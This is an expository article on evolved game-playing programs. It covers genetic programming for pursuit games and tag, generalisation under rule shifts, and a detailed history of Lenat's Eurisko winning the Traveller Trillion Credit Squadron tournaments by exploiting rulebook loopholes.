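# Evolved and self-modifying game-playing programs: what they achieved and how far it generalised

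## Evolving a program when only the framework is written by hand

Genetic programming produces computer programs by search. People write a framework, which consists of a small programming language, rules for altering programs, and a way of scoring them. A computer then generates thousands of programs, tests them, alters the better ones and tests again. The method dates from around 1990, and researchers applied it to games almost from the start, because a game comes with its own scoring. They have since evolved players for backgammon, chess endgames and simulated tank battles, among others.

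It is fairly easy to find out how good an evolved program is by having it play, but harder to establish how far its skill generalises. Whether the program still plays well when somebody changes the map, the opponent or the rules is a separate question from whether the system that evolved it can produce a new program that copes with the change.

### The loop

The evolved programs are usually short formulas built from functions and inputs. Functions, such as addition or "if a is less than b, return c, otherwise d", take values and return a value. Inputs, such as a sensor reading, a distance or a constant, supply the values. A formula can be drawn as a tree, with functions at the forks and inputs at the tips of the branches.

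Koza, in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, describes a real case that is small enough to tell whole. A pursuer chases an evader across an open plane, at speed 1.0 against 0.67. At each step the program receives two numbers, the evader's position relative to the pursuer, and returns one, the angle in which to run. The functions are the four arithmetic operations and the exponential. Division carries a patch (dividing by zero returns zero), so that any formula the computer throws together will at least run. From there the search goes like this:

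1. The computer assembles a first population of programs at random, 500 of them in this case. Nearly all are useless.
2. Each program plays, and its result becomes its fitness, the score that decides its chances of having offspring. Koza started the evader from ten random positions and added up the time to capture, with a cut-off at 100 steps for each.
3. The computer selects parents by a lottery that favours high fitness. Reynolds, in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, drew seven programs at random and took the best of the seven. Mediocre programs still breed now and then, which keeps some variety in the population.
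4. Variation operators make new programs out of the selected ones. Crossover cuts a branch from one parent and grafts in a branch from another. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen part of a single program with new random material. Some programs pass through as plain copies.
5. The new programs replace old ones, and the computer goes back to step 2, until a program is good enough or the allotted number of generations runs out.

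Systems differ considerably in how they produce new programs. Koza made 90% of each generation by crossover and 10% by copying, and used no mutation. *GEGELATI* (Desnos, Sourbier and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that deletes the worst programs each round and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors. Recent systems, including the one in *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025), use a language model to propose changes.

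In one of Koza's runs, a pursuer that handled all ten starting positions appeared in the 17th generation, and it also handled the 1,000 positions he then tried it on. Of 111 runs, 55% had produced a solution after 51 generations. If each run fails with probability 0.45, then *K* runs all fail with probability 0.45 to the power *K*. Pushing that below 1% takes log 0.01 / log 0.45 ≈ 5.8, so six runs. The best strategy in this game is simply to run straight at the evader, yet six runs of 51 generations, with 500 programs per generation, come to 153,000 programs.

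### A worked example

In an invented game simple enough to check by hand, a pursuer stands on cell 0 of a line of numbered cells. A quarry on cell *x* runs *v* cells per tick (to the left if *v* is negative). The pursuer leaps, lands two ticks later, and catches the quarry if it lands on the quarry's cell. The program has to return the landing cell. Its functions are +, − and ×, and its inputs are *x*, *v* and whole-number constants. Fitness is the number of catches in five cases.

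A person sees quickly that the answer is *x* + 2*v*. The search starts without it. Suppose the random first population contains these two programs:

```
 Parent A            Parent B

    +                   −
   / \                 / \
  x   ×               ×   x
     / \             / \
    v   v           2   v
```

Crossover swaps the branch *v* × *v* in A with the branch 2 × *v* in B, producing two children. A mutation then changes the constant in one child from 2 to 3. The table shows the landing cell each program returns in each case and the invented scores that result.

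| | x=3, v=1 | x=−2, v=2 | x=4, v=−1 | x=0, v=3 | x=5, v=0 | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry's cell after two ticks | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | |
| Parent A: x + v×v | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Parent B: 2×v − x | −1 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| First child: x + 2×v | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Second child: v×v − x | −2 | 6 | −3 | 9 | −5 | 0 |
| Mutant: x + 3×v | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Parent A catches a quarry that stands still or runs at speed 2, because at those two speeds *v* × *v* equals 2 × *v*. Parent B catches only a quarry that starts on the pursuer's own cell. The first child inherited a sound half from each parent and catches everything. The second child, from the same cut, catches nothing, and the mutation ruins a perfect program. Selection discards the failures, so a search can tolerate a great many of them. But a reasonable share of the new programs must be useful,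 and that share depends on the representation, the form in which the programs are written. In this language, changing one constant shifts how far ahead of the quarry the pursuer aims, which is a sensible effect for a small edit. In a language where the same edit scrambled the whole formula, the search would be little better than guessing.

Real runs do produce formulas this short. In Reynolds's experiments with the children's game of tag, one successful evader was, in effect, `max(0, y)`, where *y* is how far ahead the pursuer is. The result is how far the evader turns, measured in full revolutions. If the pursuer is behind, *y* is negative, so the result is zero and the evader runs straight on. If the pursuer is in front, the evader turns by a more or less arbitrary amount, and keeps turning until it happens to face away. In a run where both players had the same speed, this was enough to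 leave the pursuers in serious trouble.

### What people still supply

Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, list what the user must specify before a run: the inputs, the functions, the fitness measure, settings such as population size, and rules for stopping the run and picking the winner. The loop that follows is the same for every problem, and usually nobody intervenes except perhaps to end the run. Sipper (2010), in *Evolutionary Games*, adds the program's architecture, the fixed skeleton into which the evolved parts fit. For games, the list should also include the simulator, the code that plays out each contest.

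So "only the framework was specified" means that people supplied the language (with its skeleton, if any), the inputs, the simulator, the score, the stopping rule, and settings such as population size, while the search produced the formula.

A handwritten framework can still contain a lot of game knowledge. Koza's pursuit game naturally has four numbers to track, two coordinates for each player. A person noticed that only the evader's position relative to the pursuer matters, and gave the search only those two coordinates. Sipper's tanks, for the programming game Robocode, had a handwritten main loop that kept the gun and radar turning until they found an enemy, so evolution didn't have to discover that a tank should look for one. Three evolved formulas then set how far to move, how far to turn the tank and how far to turn the gun, and they could use the enemy's distance, bearing, speed and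 remaining energy. In *Evolving Game-Playing Strategies with Genetic Programming*, Sipper counts over 20 building blocks designed for backgammon.

In Reynolds's early runs, every program had to consist of one branch for chasing and one for fleeing, a constraint he calls a "hint" from the user. A later run without it improved more slowly. The comparison is weak because the runs also differed in size limit and in the use of mutation, and Reynolds wanted more runs before concluding much from it. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues also acknowledge human help in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond*, where they describe evolving their players with genetic programming after they had "imbued the evolutionary process with human intelligence".

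### Coevolution and self-modification

Koza's pursuers trained against a perfect evader, which he could write because the game is trivial. For most games, nobody has a perfect opponent. Coevolution instead scores programs on their play against other evolving programs, so the test gets harder as the opponents improve. In Reynolds's work on tag, each new program played 24 games of 25 steps, four against each of six opponents drawn from the current population, and its fitness was the share of time it spent not being "it".

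The weakness of coevolution is that fitness becomes relative. Koza gives the example of a population of boxers who throw only left punches. A fighter who can block only lefts looks excellent among them but mediocre against anyone who also throws rights. Testing against an outside benchmark helps. Reynolds tested one of the top players from his best run against the optimal strategy, which had played no part in selection, and the evolved player scored 49.3% over 100 games, nearly even. Coevolution isn't always the better choice. Sipper's group tried it for Robocode but got better tanks by scoring them against three fixed opponents.

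A self-modifying program changes its own code or rules, or the rules by which it makes such changes. Ordinary genetic programming is not self-modifying, because crossover and mutation stay as people wrote them and the finished player does not change itself while it plays. Eurisko, whose fleets won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, was self-modifying because its heuristics (rules of thumb for guiding search) could create and change other heuristics.

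### Kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between the conditions in which a program evolved and those in which it is tested. The leaping game can illustrate the full range of shifts, from trivial to total.

| Shift | Example | What still holds for the old program |
|---|---|---|
| New random events | The quarry sometimes stumbles, and the test uses fresh dice rolls | Everything except the luck |
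| New starting position or map | Values of x and v that never came up in selection | Inputs, moves, rules and opponent |
| New opponent | A quarry that doubles back once the pursuer has taken off | Inputs, moves and rules |
| Changed rules | The leap takes three ticks | Inputs and moves, with different consequences |
| A different game | Backgammon | Very little: there is no x or v to read |
| A domain outside games | Designing an electrical circuit | Not even an opponent to beat |

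The order follows how much of the framework survives, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) sets out a comparable ladder of eight levels, from new objects and agents, through new relations and interactions, to new rules, goals and events. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) cautions that each level can produce both easy and hard changes. That seems true of games as well. A new opponent who plays badly causes no trouble, but a small rule change can be ruinous. According to *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), slightly different "house rules" rarely bother human players but can make learned players fail catastrophically. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates two kinds of rule change. The world may respond differently to the same action, as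 when the leap takes longer, or the same outcome may earn a different reward, as when landing one cell short starts to count.

Playing a game under changed rules is a different problem from playing a different game. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the standard formal treatment, describes a family of levels, each fixed by a "context" such as a random seed or a list of parameters. The context may alter the starting state, the way the world changes and the reward, but the available moves stay the same, so a game with other moves falls outside the family. (The context could formally include opponents too, but the survey leaves out games with several learning players because the methods for them are so different.) The leaping program can't be tested on backgammon until somebody decides what *x* and *v* mean on a backgammon board, and making that decision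 is already part of adapting the program to the new game.

### The generalisation gap

Within the family there is a simple measure. A held-out case is a map, opponent or starting position that never served for selection. For a program *p*,

*gap(p) = mean score of p on the selection cases − mean score of p on the held-out cases.*

The leaping game can illustrate this gap with invented numbers. If the framework's author carelessly chose ten selection cases in which the quarry always stood still or ran at speed 2, *x* + *v* × *v* would catch it in all ten, for a mean score of 1.0. The correct formula, *x* + 2*v*, would score the same, so selection would not favour it. On ten held-out cases, two at each of the speeds −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, *x* + *v* × *v* would catch only the four at speeds 0 and 2, for a mean of 0.4. Its gap would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The correct formula would score 1.0 on both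 sets and have a gap of zero.

A program that never catches anything also has a gap of zero between its selection and held-out scores, so the gap should not be read alone. The held-out cases may also be easier. Parent A scored 0.4 on the five cases in the table above, but if it were tested only on quarries that stand still, it would score 1.0. Its gap would then be −0.6, which would make it appear to generalise very well. The survey recommends reporting the gap in addition to the held-out score, never in its place. A report should also state how the held-out cases differ from the selection cases. Koza's pursuer handled all ten of its selection cases and all 1,000 cases in the retest, so its gap was zero, but this shows only that it generalised to new starting positions, because the retest used the same perfect evader.

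### Reuse and re-evolution

After a shift, one can test the old program under the new conditions, which is reuse, or run the search again, which is re-evolution. Suppose the leap in the invented game now takes three ticks. The old champion, *x* + 2*v*, fails the test of reuse because it lands short of every moving quarry and catches only the one in five that stands still. The search then runs again with the same language, inputs and score, and only the simulator updated. The mutant *x* + 3*v*, a single edit away from the old champion, now catches all five, where it caught one before the shift, so the system passes the test of re-evolution.

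Work on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, makes much the same distinction. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reserves "zero-shot" for agents that get no practice after the change, and contrasts this with transfer learning and meta-learning, which allow several episodes of adjustment. *NovelGym* (2024) tests an agent immediately after a change and again while it adapts. Starting a new search from the old population instead of a random one would be an intermediate case, and ought to count as re-evolution because selection is acting again.

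Claims that a method is general often rest on evolving a new program for each game. Desnos and colleagues report that tangled program graphs, a form of genetic programming in which many small programs bid for control, have performed comparably to deep learning across 55 Atari video games. The method evolves each game's graph from scratch, so the result is good evidence that one framework can serve many games, but it does not show whether a graph evolved for one game could play another.

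Each re-evolution takes computation, and even a very simple chase took 153,000 programs. Re-evolution can also succeed only if the framework still allows a program that solves the new problem. Suppose the quarry in the leaping game starts to accelerate, at a rate that differs from case to case. No formula in *x* and *v* can catch it reliably, however long the search runs, because the programs have no way to read the acceleration. The search may well find a perfect player again, but only after a person has identified what changed and added an input for it.

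## Eurisko and the Traveller fleet tournaments of 1981 and 1982

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, won a wargame tournament with a fleet that his program Eurisko had largely designed. The organisers then changed the rules, and a year later he and the program won again with a very different fleet. The second win was a public test, against human opponents, of a fleet re-evolved after a rule change.

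Most of the evidence on both wins comes from Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO*. Lenat wrote the program, ran it and played in the tournaments himself, so his account calls for some caution, though it describes his own part in the wins more frankly than many popular retellings do.

### Units, agendas and heuristics

Eurisko keeps its knowledge in units. A unit describes one concept through named slots, each of which holds a value or a pointer to another unit. Lenat prints the unit for the energy gun, one of the weapons in the game. Some of its slots are these:

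| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical game object | The classes the gun belongs to |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | A pointer to the unit with the gun's hit tables |
| Worth | 100, initially 500 | How useful the gun is on a ship, from 0 to 1,000 |
| MyWorth | 400, initially 500 | How useful this unit has been to Eurisko's own work |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | One of nine weapons examined was an energy gun |
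| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |

In dozens of simulated battles, ships with energy guns kept losing because other ships could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless, so the gun's Worth dropped. MyWorth dropped because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and gained very little.

Heuristics are units too. Their If slots hold conditions, including a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply and a slower test of whether it does. Their Then slots hold actions, such as defining a new concept or proposing a conjecture. Since a heuristic has the same form as a weapon or a ship, any heuristic that can modify units can also modify heuristics. One heuristic is to generalise an operator that has often succeeded, and Eurisko applied it to another heuristic just as it would have to a mathematical operation.

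Broad topics, such as games or number theory, each have an agenda, a list of proposed tasks with reasons and priorities. The program runs three nested loops, and each of them selects something, executes it and reviews the outcome (Lenat calls the review a "post-mortem"):

1. The outer loop selects a topic and stays with it for a while, usually minutes of computing time and occasionally days.
2. The middle loop takes the top task on that topic's agenda and checks whether the reasons for it still hold. If they have gone stale and the task now ranks below the next one, it goes back into the list. A task that fails usually returns to the agenda, together with new tasks that might clear the obstacle.
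3. The inner loop collects the heuristics attached to the concept in question, or to more general concepts above it, and runs those whose conditions hold. It records the time and memory they used and the units they created.

Eurisko's preparation for the tournament began as an ordinary task of this kind. Lenat had added a unit for playing a fleet battle, but the unit had no examples, so a general heuristic put "find examples" on the games agenda. Finding each example meant designing fleets and simulating a battle between them. Lenat also directed the program to the games topic by pointing to it with a cursor.

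The loops were also stored as units, so in principle the program could rewrite its own control code. Lenat had wanted this from the start, but he reports that every such change produced bugs. The self-modification relevant to the tournaments took place in the heuristics.

### A trillion credits to spend

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS), a contest between spaceship fleets that belongs to the role-playing game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, following well over a hundred pages of rules about what ships cost and can do. Armour, agility, fuel, weapons and backup systems all compete for money and space. The fleet as a whole must also meet requirements such as having enough ships that can refuel the others.

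Lenat estimates that each ship has about 50 parameters, with around ten values for each, and that a fleet can have up to 100 distinct ships. That allows about 10^50 designs for a single ship. A fleet of 100 independently designed ships has about 10^5000 possible designs, or somewhat fewer if the order of the ships is ignored, which is far too many to search systematically. Lenat describes most battles as tactically trivial because the designs of the two fleets decide the outcome. This made the game suitable for a program that could design fleets but was of little use for commanding them in battle.

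Before the search began, Lenat and his colleagues typed in 146 new units covering weapons, kinds of damage, the rules of combat and general notions such as "game" and "two-person game". They supplied three new heuristics to manage the simulations by checking whether a battle had ended, projecting a likely winner and catching endless loops. The energy gun's unit, which Lenat made by editing the unit for a nuclear missile, is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. The unit with the gun's hit tables followed 14 minutes later.

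He also gave Eurisko a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun built along its spine. According to Lenat, the game's designers had used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix under linear constraints, and concluded that about 20 very large ships were optimal. Most of the human entrants brought similar fleets.

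### How the fleets evolved

Eurisko worked partly like the genetic programming described earlier. Mutation operators changed the number of ships, their size or their weapons. The TCS rules eliminated illegal fleets before any battles were simulated. The remaining fleets fought, and the winner became the basis for further changes. At this level Eurisko evolved a design, a long list of settings, rather than a program. Lenat describes a succession of champions, each beating its predecessor and a few random ancestors, but mentions no large population or crossover.

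The main difference was that after each battle, Eurisko tried to extract a design rule from the result. It listed the differences between winner and loser and framed many general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. Suppose the winning fleet had more ships and smaller guns than the loser. "Prefer more ships" and "prefer smaller guns" would both explain the win. Eurisko first checked the candidates against its records of earlier battles. If both survived, it designed new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the other, and had them fight. When results were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it kept all the rules involved at a lower worth and tried a very different design next.

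The surviving rules then steered later mutations, so Eurisko's proposals shifted with experience. Lenat reports that the mutations were random at first, but that patterns soon emerged: more ships, more armour and smaller ships were better. Ordinary genetic programming uses fixed operators, so after a thousand defeats of thinly armoured ships it still proposes thin armour as readily as thick, except to the extent that it starts from better parents.

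This was valuable because the simulations were slow. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes on a Xerox 1100, a personal computer built to run the programming language Lisp. Koza's simple chase needed up to 153,000 programs, and that many two-minute battles would have taken 5,100 hours. Lenat reports that Eurisko used 1,300 hours of processor time in total for this work. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984), a journalist who interviewed Lenat, puts the number of battles at about 10,000. Together, these figures imply an average of just under eight minutes per battle, which is within the reported range. But Lenat revised his paper in October 1982, so the 1,300 hours may include the work for the second tournament.

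The rules Eurisko induced could be useful even when the reasoning behind them was wrong. Energy guns failed because armour stopped them. They are also useless at long range, and Eurisko derived the rule that a weapon that can't hit at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat considers this a good rule, though it misses the main reason energy guns failed.

Some of the oddest elements of the fleet arose by accident. In one simulation, an otherwise dreadful fleet included a tiny, very agile, purely defensive ship. The nearly victorious enemy failed to hit it round after round, so the fleet could never lose completely. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one such ship, and a more general rule started a search for something that could destroy it. The search produced a ship with the largest possible guidance computer, the slowest possible engines and a single enormous accelerator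 weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam does nothing to an armoured hull, but it is easy to aim. Any normal warship would have easily destroyed this design, which was useful only against an enemy who had also thought of the tiny ship.

Eurisko also derived a general rule from the whole process, which Lenat calls the "nearly extreme" heuristic. The rule is that in almost every TCS design decision, the right choice is close to the limit but not at it. The main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and carried one of each type of small weapon rather than none or many. The fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

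### The fleet of 1981

The game's magazine published the winning fleet. Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*, a collection of mailing-list messages that Traveller players exchanged in 1995, reproduce the designs:

| Class | Number | Tons per ship | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Heavy armour, agility 2, many small weapons |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Built to carry drop tanks and a fighter |
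| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | One large meson gun each, agility 0 |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | One large particle accelerator each, agility 0 |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Agility 6 |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Carried as fighters |

The main class of "small ships" weighed over 11,000 tons and was small only in comparison with the very large conventional ships. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's reconstruction of the event, identifies the Wasps as the unhittable lifeboats and the Quellers as the ships meant to kill them. It also explains the long design codes, which don't quite match Lenat's description. He mentions one small defensive ship, but the listing has seven Wasps, and he describes the lifeboat killer as unarmoured, but the Queller's code appears to include some armour. He may have simplified, or the final designs may have differed from those that first appeared in simulation.

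Lenat had never played TCS before the tournament, which took place in San Mateo, California, over the weekend of 4 July. It was a six-round knockout, with every fleet restored to full strength after each battle. The table shows how a typical battle went, according to Lenat. The last two columns are calculated from his rounded numbers.

| | Eurisko's fleet | Opponent's fleet | Eurisko's loss since previous row | Opponent's loss since previous row |
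|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 | | |
| After the first exchange of fire | 81 | 15 | 16% | 25% |
| After the second | 70 | 11 | 14% | 27% |
| After the fourth | 46 | 1 | 34% | 91% |
| After the fifth | not given | 0 | | 100% |

In the first exchange the opponent sinks three ships for every one it loses, but it loses a larger share of its fleet. Each of its giants has one gun that can destroy a ship in a single shot. Even if all twenty guns had hit, Eurisko would have lost 20 of its 96 ships, or 21%, while the opponent lost a quarter of its fleet. A gun powerful enough to destroy a battleship was largely wasted on a ship that was one of 75. Each giant that sank also removed a large part of the opponent's remaining firepower, so the opponent's fire weakened faster than Eurisko's.

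Between the second and fourth exchanges, Eurisko lost 24 ships to an enemy with at most eleven left, so each enemy ship averaged more than one kill per exchange. Either the giants' secondary weapons destroyed some of the ships or Lenat's numbers are only approximate.

Only the first of the tournament's six rounds was fought to the end. In Johnson's account, the opponent in that round sank fifty of Eurisko's ships and lost nineteen of its own in four exchanges. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange.

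In the final, Lenat met a fleet broadly like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large guns. The opposing fleet had no fast ships and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he began to lose, he could leave only his tiny, unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle, as often as he liked. The opponent worked through the calculations and surrendered. The threat of using that ship decided the final, so the result is no evidence of which armoured fleet would have won in open battle.

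The earlier opponents were not a severe test of generalisation either. Their fleets were held-out cases, but most had about twenty behemoths. Eurisko's search had begun from a fleet of twenty behemoths, so its champions had been beating similar fleets from the start.

Lenat calls the winner the ranking player in the United States, but Hobby Pages counts three TCS competitions in 1981, the other two in New Jersey and Wisconsin. Each had a different winner, and there was no play-off. The other two winners had conventional fleets, so the blogger thinks Eurisko's fleet would have beaten theirs. That seems likely enough, given what happened to the conventional fleets in San Mateo.

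### Gaps in the rulebook

Much of the fleet's strength came from loopholes, features of the rules that let a player win without the skill the designers had in mind. The clearest was in the rule for crew hits, which cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first crew hit killed one person and had no effect on the ship.

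Another loophole explains the single laser that most of the ships carried among their 50 or so weapon batteries. Lenat says it was there only to absorb damage, because the rules distributed hits unrealistically. Players who saw the designs in 1995 were baffled at first. In a message collected by Munn and colleagues, Kenneth Hagler went through the fleet class by class, found it slow, clumsy and full of feeble weapons, and asked how it could have won. Hans Rancke-Madsen suspected that the feeble weapons served as a kind of armour. The defender could choose which system of a given type a hit destroyed, and so could sacrifice a worthless gun to protect a valuable one.

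Lenat writes that little of what Eurisko found is likely to apply to real naval design and that most of it concerned the fine details of the TCS rules. He thinks it helped that the program had few built-in assumptions. Human designers borrowed principles that hold in real life and got reasonable fleets, while Eurisko explored parts of the rulebook that nobody had tried.

A fleet that depends on loopholes ought to be fragile when the rules change. Hagler noticed that no ship in it could make an interstellar jump without its drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. In a longer campaign, an enemy could shoot the tanks off, withdraw to a safe distance and wait a month for the whole fleet to run out of fuel. This didn't matter in a single tournament battle. Rancke-Madsen guessed that the fleet would lose in a campaign both men knew, where the referee had changed many of the rules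 and allowed whatever made sense. Nobody on the list tested this, but the tournament organisers soon changed their own rules.

### The rule change of 1982

The tournament directors were dismayed that such a bizarre fleet had won and that a milder version of it had come second. For 1982 they changed the rules to remove the features Eurisko had exploited. A ban on repairing damaged ships, for example, made the unhittable ship nearly worthless, since the rest of the fleet could no longer recover behind it. Some of the changes may not have been aimed at Eurisko. According to Hobby Pages' reading of the game's booklet, the permitted technology level seems to have risen by one each year.

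The result was a failure as a test of reuse. Lenat says that the rule changes made many of Eurisko's best designs and design rules illegal or useless. Its design rules about particular weapons and ships were specific to the 1981 rulebook, and most no longer applied.

Lenat ran Eurisko again under the new rules, and most of the general heuristics from the previous year still held. The "nearly extreme" heuristic quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which became important in the final fleet. Most ships in that fleet were very fast and had no armour, whereas the main ships of 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured. Experienced players jeered again, because the fleet still had no large guns even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. The fleet won, and the opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot, this time because of the ships with no defence.

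The same heuristic could lead to thick armour in one year and none in the next because it recommends going close to an extreme without specifying which one. It narrows the search by excluding moderate designs. For a hypothetical ship with 50 settings and ten possible values for each, trying only the second-lowest and second-highest values cuts the number of designs from 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15, which is still far too many to simulate. The battles determine which end is better under the current rules. A rule such as "buy more armour" fixes that choice in advance, so it can become wrong as soon as the rulebook changes.

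The best evidence that the old heuristics saved time comes from Johnson's interview with Lenat. Lenat told him that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, and that in the first year a week would not have been enough for the program to find a winning fleet. In the terms used earlier, this was re-evolution from a partly trained starting point. The program carried over its rules for searching, as well as any old designs that were still legal.

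The contribution of those rules is hard to judge because other things also carried over. The simulator and most of the 146 units already existed and needed only amendment, and Lenat had a year's experience and had seen a tournament. He reports no comparison in which Eurisko started on the 1982 rules without its old heuristics, or in which plain random mutation had the same number of hours. He does report a similar comparison in a simulation of biological evolution, where random mutation made almost no progress and mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress. Without such a comparison for Traveller, the 1982 win shows that Lenat and Eurisko together could adapt to a substantial revision of one game, but not whether the heuristics made this possible.

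The shift was also limited. Players still spent a trillion credits on ships described by much the same parameters, and the designs still decided the battles. In both years the winning fleet consisted of many ships without large guns, so at least one broad design lesson carried over, along with the rules for searching.

Eurisko did not compete in a third tournament. In his paper, Lenat looked forward to the 1983 tournament, whose rules abolished drop tanks and would have forced a complete redesign. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he withdrew.

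Popular retellings have confused the two fleets. One common version gives the 1981 ships light armour, and another credits that year's win to small, agile ships that outmanoeuvred the battleships, which fits the 1982 fleet far better. The best-known story about 1982 is that Eurisko found it was allowed to destroy its own ships and so could keep much the same strategy as before. Lenat doesn't mention this in his 1983 paper, written within months of the event, and neither does Johnson in his 1984 article. Keeping the strategy is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's description, in which the fleet went from slow and armoured to fast and unarmoured. The story could still have some basis in a detail that Lenat left out. Hobby Pages searched for the 1982 fleet list without success, so the story remains unconfirmed.

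### Whose victory it was

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and held that "neither party could have won alone". He does not explain how he arrived at these percentages, which are best read as a rough judgement. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after a night's run, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours, that comes to roughly a hundred reviews. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them.

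Others have stressed the human contribution. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, repeats Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand, because the program could not work out fully autonomously which of its rules deserved credit. *Douglas B. Lenat*, a 2023 obituary, also says that the program needed help from human judgement, and gives this as the reason Lenat went on to Cyc, his decades-long project to give machines common sense.

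The criticism applies more to Eurisko's heuristics than to its fleets. Fleets were scored by simulated battles, which Lenat's opinion of them could not affect, but he personally rewarded some heuristics and deleted others. It is therefore reasonable to credit the search with the strange designs of 1981, as Lenat does, while doubting how well Eurisko could have maintained a sound body of heuristics unaided. This doubt matters more for 1982, because the general heuristics that Lenat credited with surviving the rule change were the part of the system he had been curating every morning.

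A more skeptical view is that neither Lenat's taste nor Eurisko's heuristics were essential, because anyone who simulated enough battles could have won at TCS. In an online discussion, one programmer proposed testing this by trying to reproduce the win with standard machine learning and genetic programming. If a plain method found comparable fleets, Eurisko's more elaborate methods would seem unnecessary. Participants posted arguments and a copy of the fleet list, but no program or results.

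There is some support for the view that Eurisko's achievement was modest. The first patterns it found (more ships, more armour, smaller ships) are steady trends that almost any trial-and-error search could follow. The fleet that came second in 1981 was a less extreme version of the same type, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that its owner had a program like Eurisko. Some participants in the discussion also suspected that most entrants came to role-play and had little interest in exploiting the rules.

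However, the designers of TCS had used a computer too, and had arrived at twenty behemoths. Their linear model was probably the wrong tool for a game full of thresholds, such as the drop from 101 crew to 100. Eurisko had a simulator that played the battles out, which the designers apparently lacked. That difference could explain the win without invoking heuristics that improve heuristics. The tiny ship and its specialised killer are harder to explain this way. The killer loses to every ordinary warship, so a search that kept only fleets with better results against ordinary opponents would have discarded it. A plain coevolving population might still have found it, once fleets with unhittable ships had become common enough for the killer to be useful.

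In 1995 Mark Clark, who had the magazine with the winning designs to hand, told the mailing list that it called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer. According to Munn and colleagues, the published listing confirms the fleet and the win, but only Lenat's word supports the account of how he and Eurisko divided the work.

### The recovered source code

For forty years nobody could check the program itself, because Lenat did not release Eurisko's source code. When asked about it in later decades, he said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame found the code. White_Flame had started by looking for AM, Eurisko's predecessor, which explored elementary mathematics. Lenat's thesis lists AM's file names, and searching for them online led to Lenat's directories in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's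 artificial intelligence laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive had kept these files behind a password during Lenat's lifetime.

Another programmer got the code running in Medley, a revived version of Interlisp, the system Lenat had written it for. White_Flame reports that this took almost no changes. seveno4 has published that version with instructions in *EURISKO*, so anyone can now run the program and watch it work through its tasks. This refutes the suspicion that Eurisko never existed in working form. It is weaker evidence about the tournaments, because getting the program to run does not show that it can design winning fleets.

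That requires the Traveller material. White_Flame found Traveller-related files in the same directories, but they were mixed in with other files and marked far less clearly than the AM files. The announcement's title has a question mark after "Traveller". The instructions from seveno4 explain how to compile, load and start the main program, but they don't include a fleet battle. Neither source reports that anyone has reproduced the 1981 fleet.

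If the files contain a complete battle simulator, somebody could run a fairly decisive experiment. They would run Eurisko from the twenty behemoths with no morning reviews, run ordinary mutation from the same start for the same number of battles, and compare the fleets. Any surviving files from 1982 might also show whether Eurisko ever sank its own ships.

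## Genetic programming in chess endgames, backgammon, checkers and Robocode

In 2004 and 2005, Moshe Sipper's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel evolved players for chess endgames, backgammon and Robocode that are much better documented than Eurisko. The group published its building blocks in full, repeated some of its searches up to 50 times, and tested the results against programs written by hand. By contrast, in Blondie24, a checkers program that Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel had evolved a few years earlier, evolution set the weights of a neural network and wrote no formulas.

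| | GP-EndChess | GP-Gammon | GP-Robocode | Blondie24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evolved | Three formulas that score a position | Two formulas that score a position | Three formulas that steer a tank and its gun | 5,046 network weights and the value of a king |
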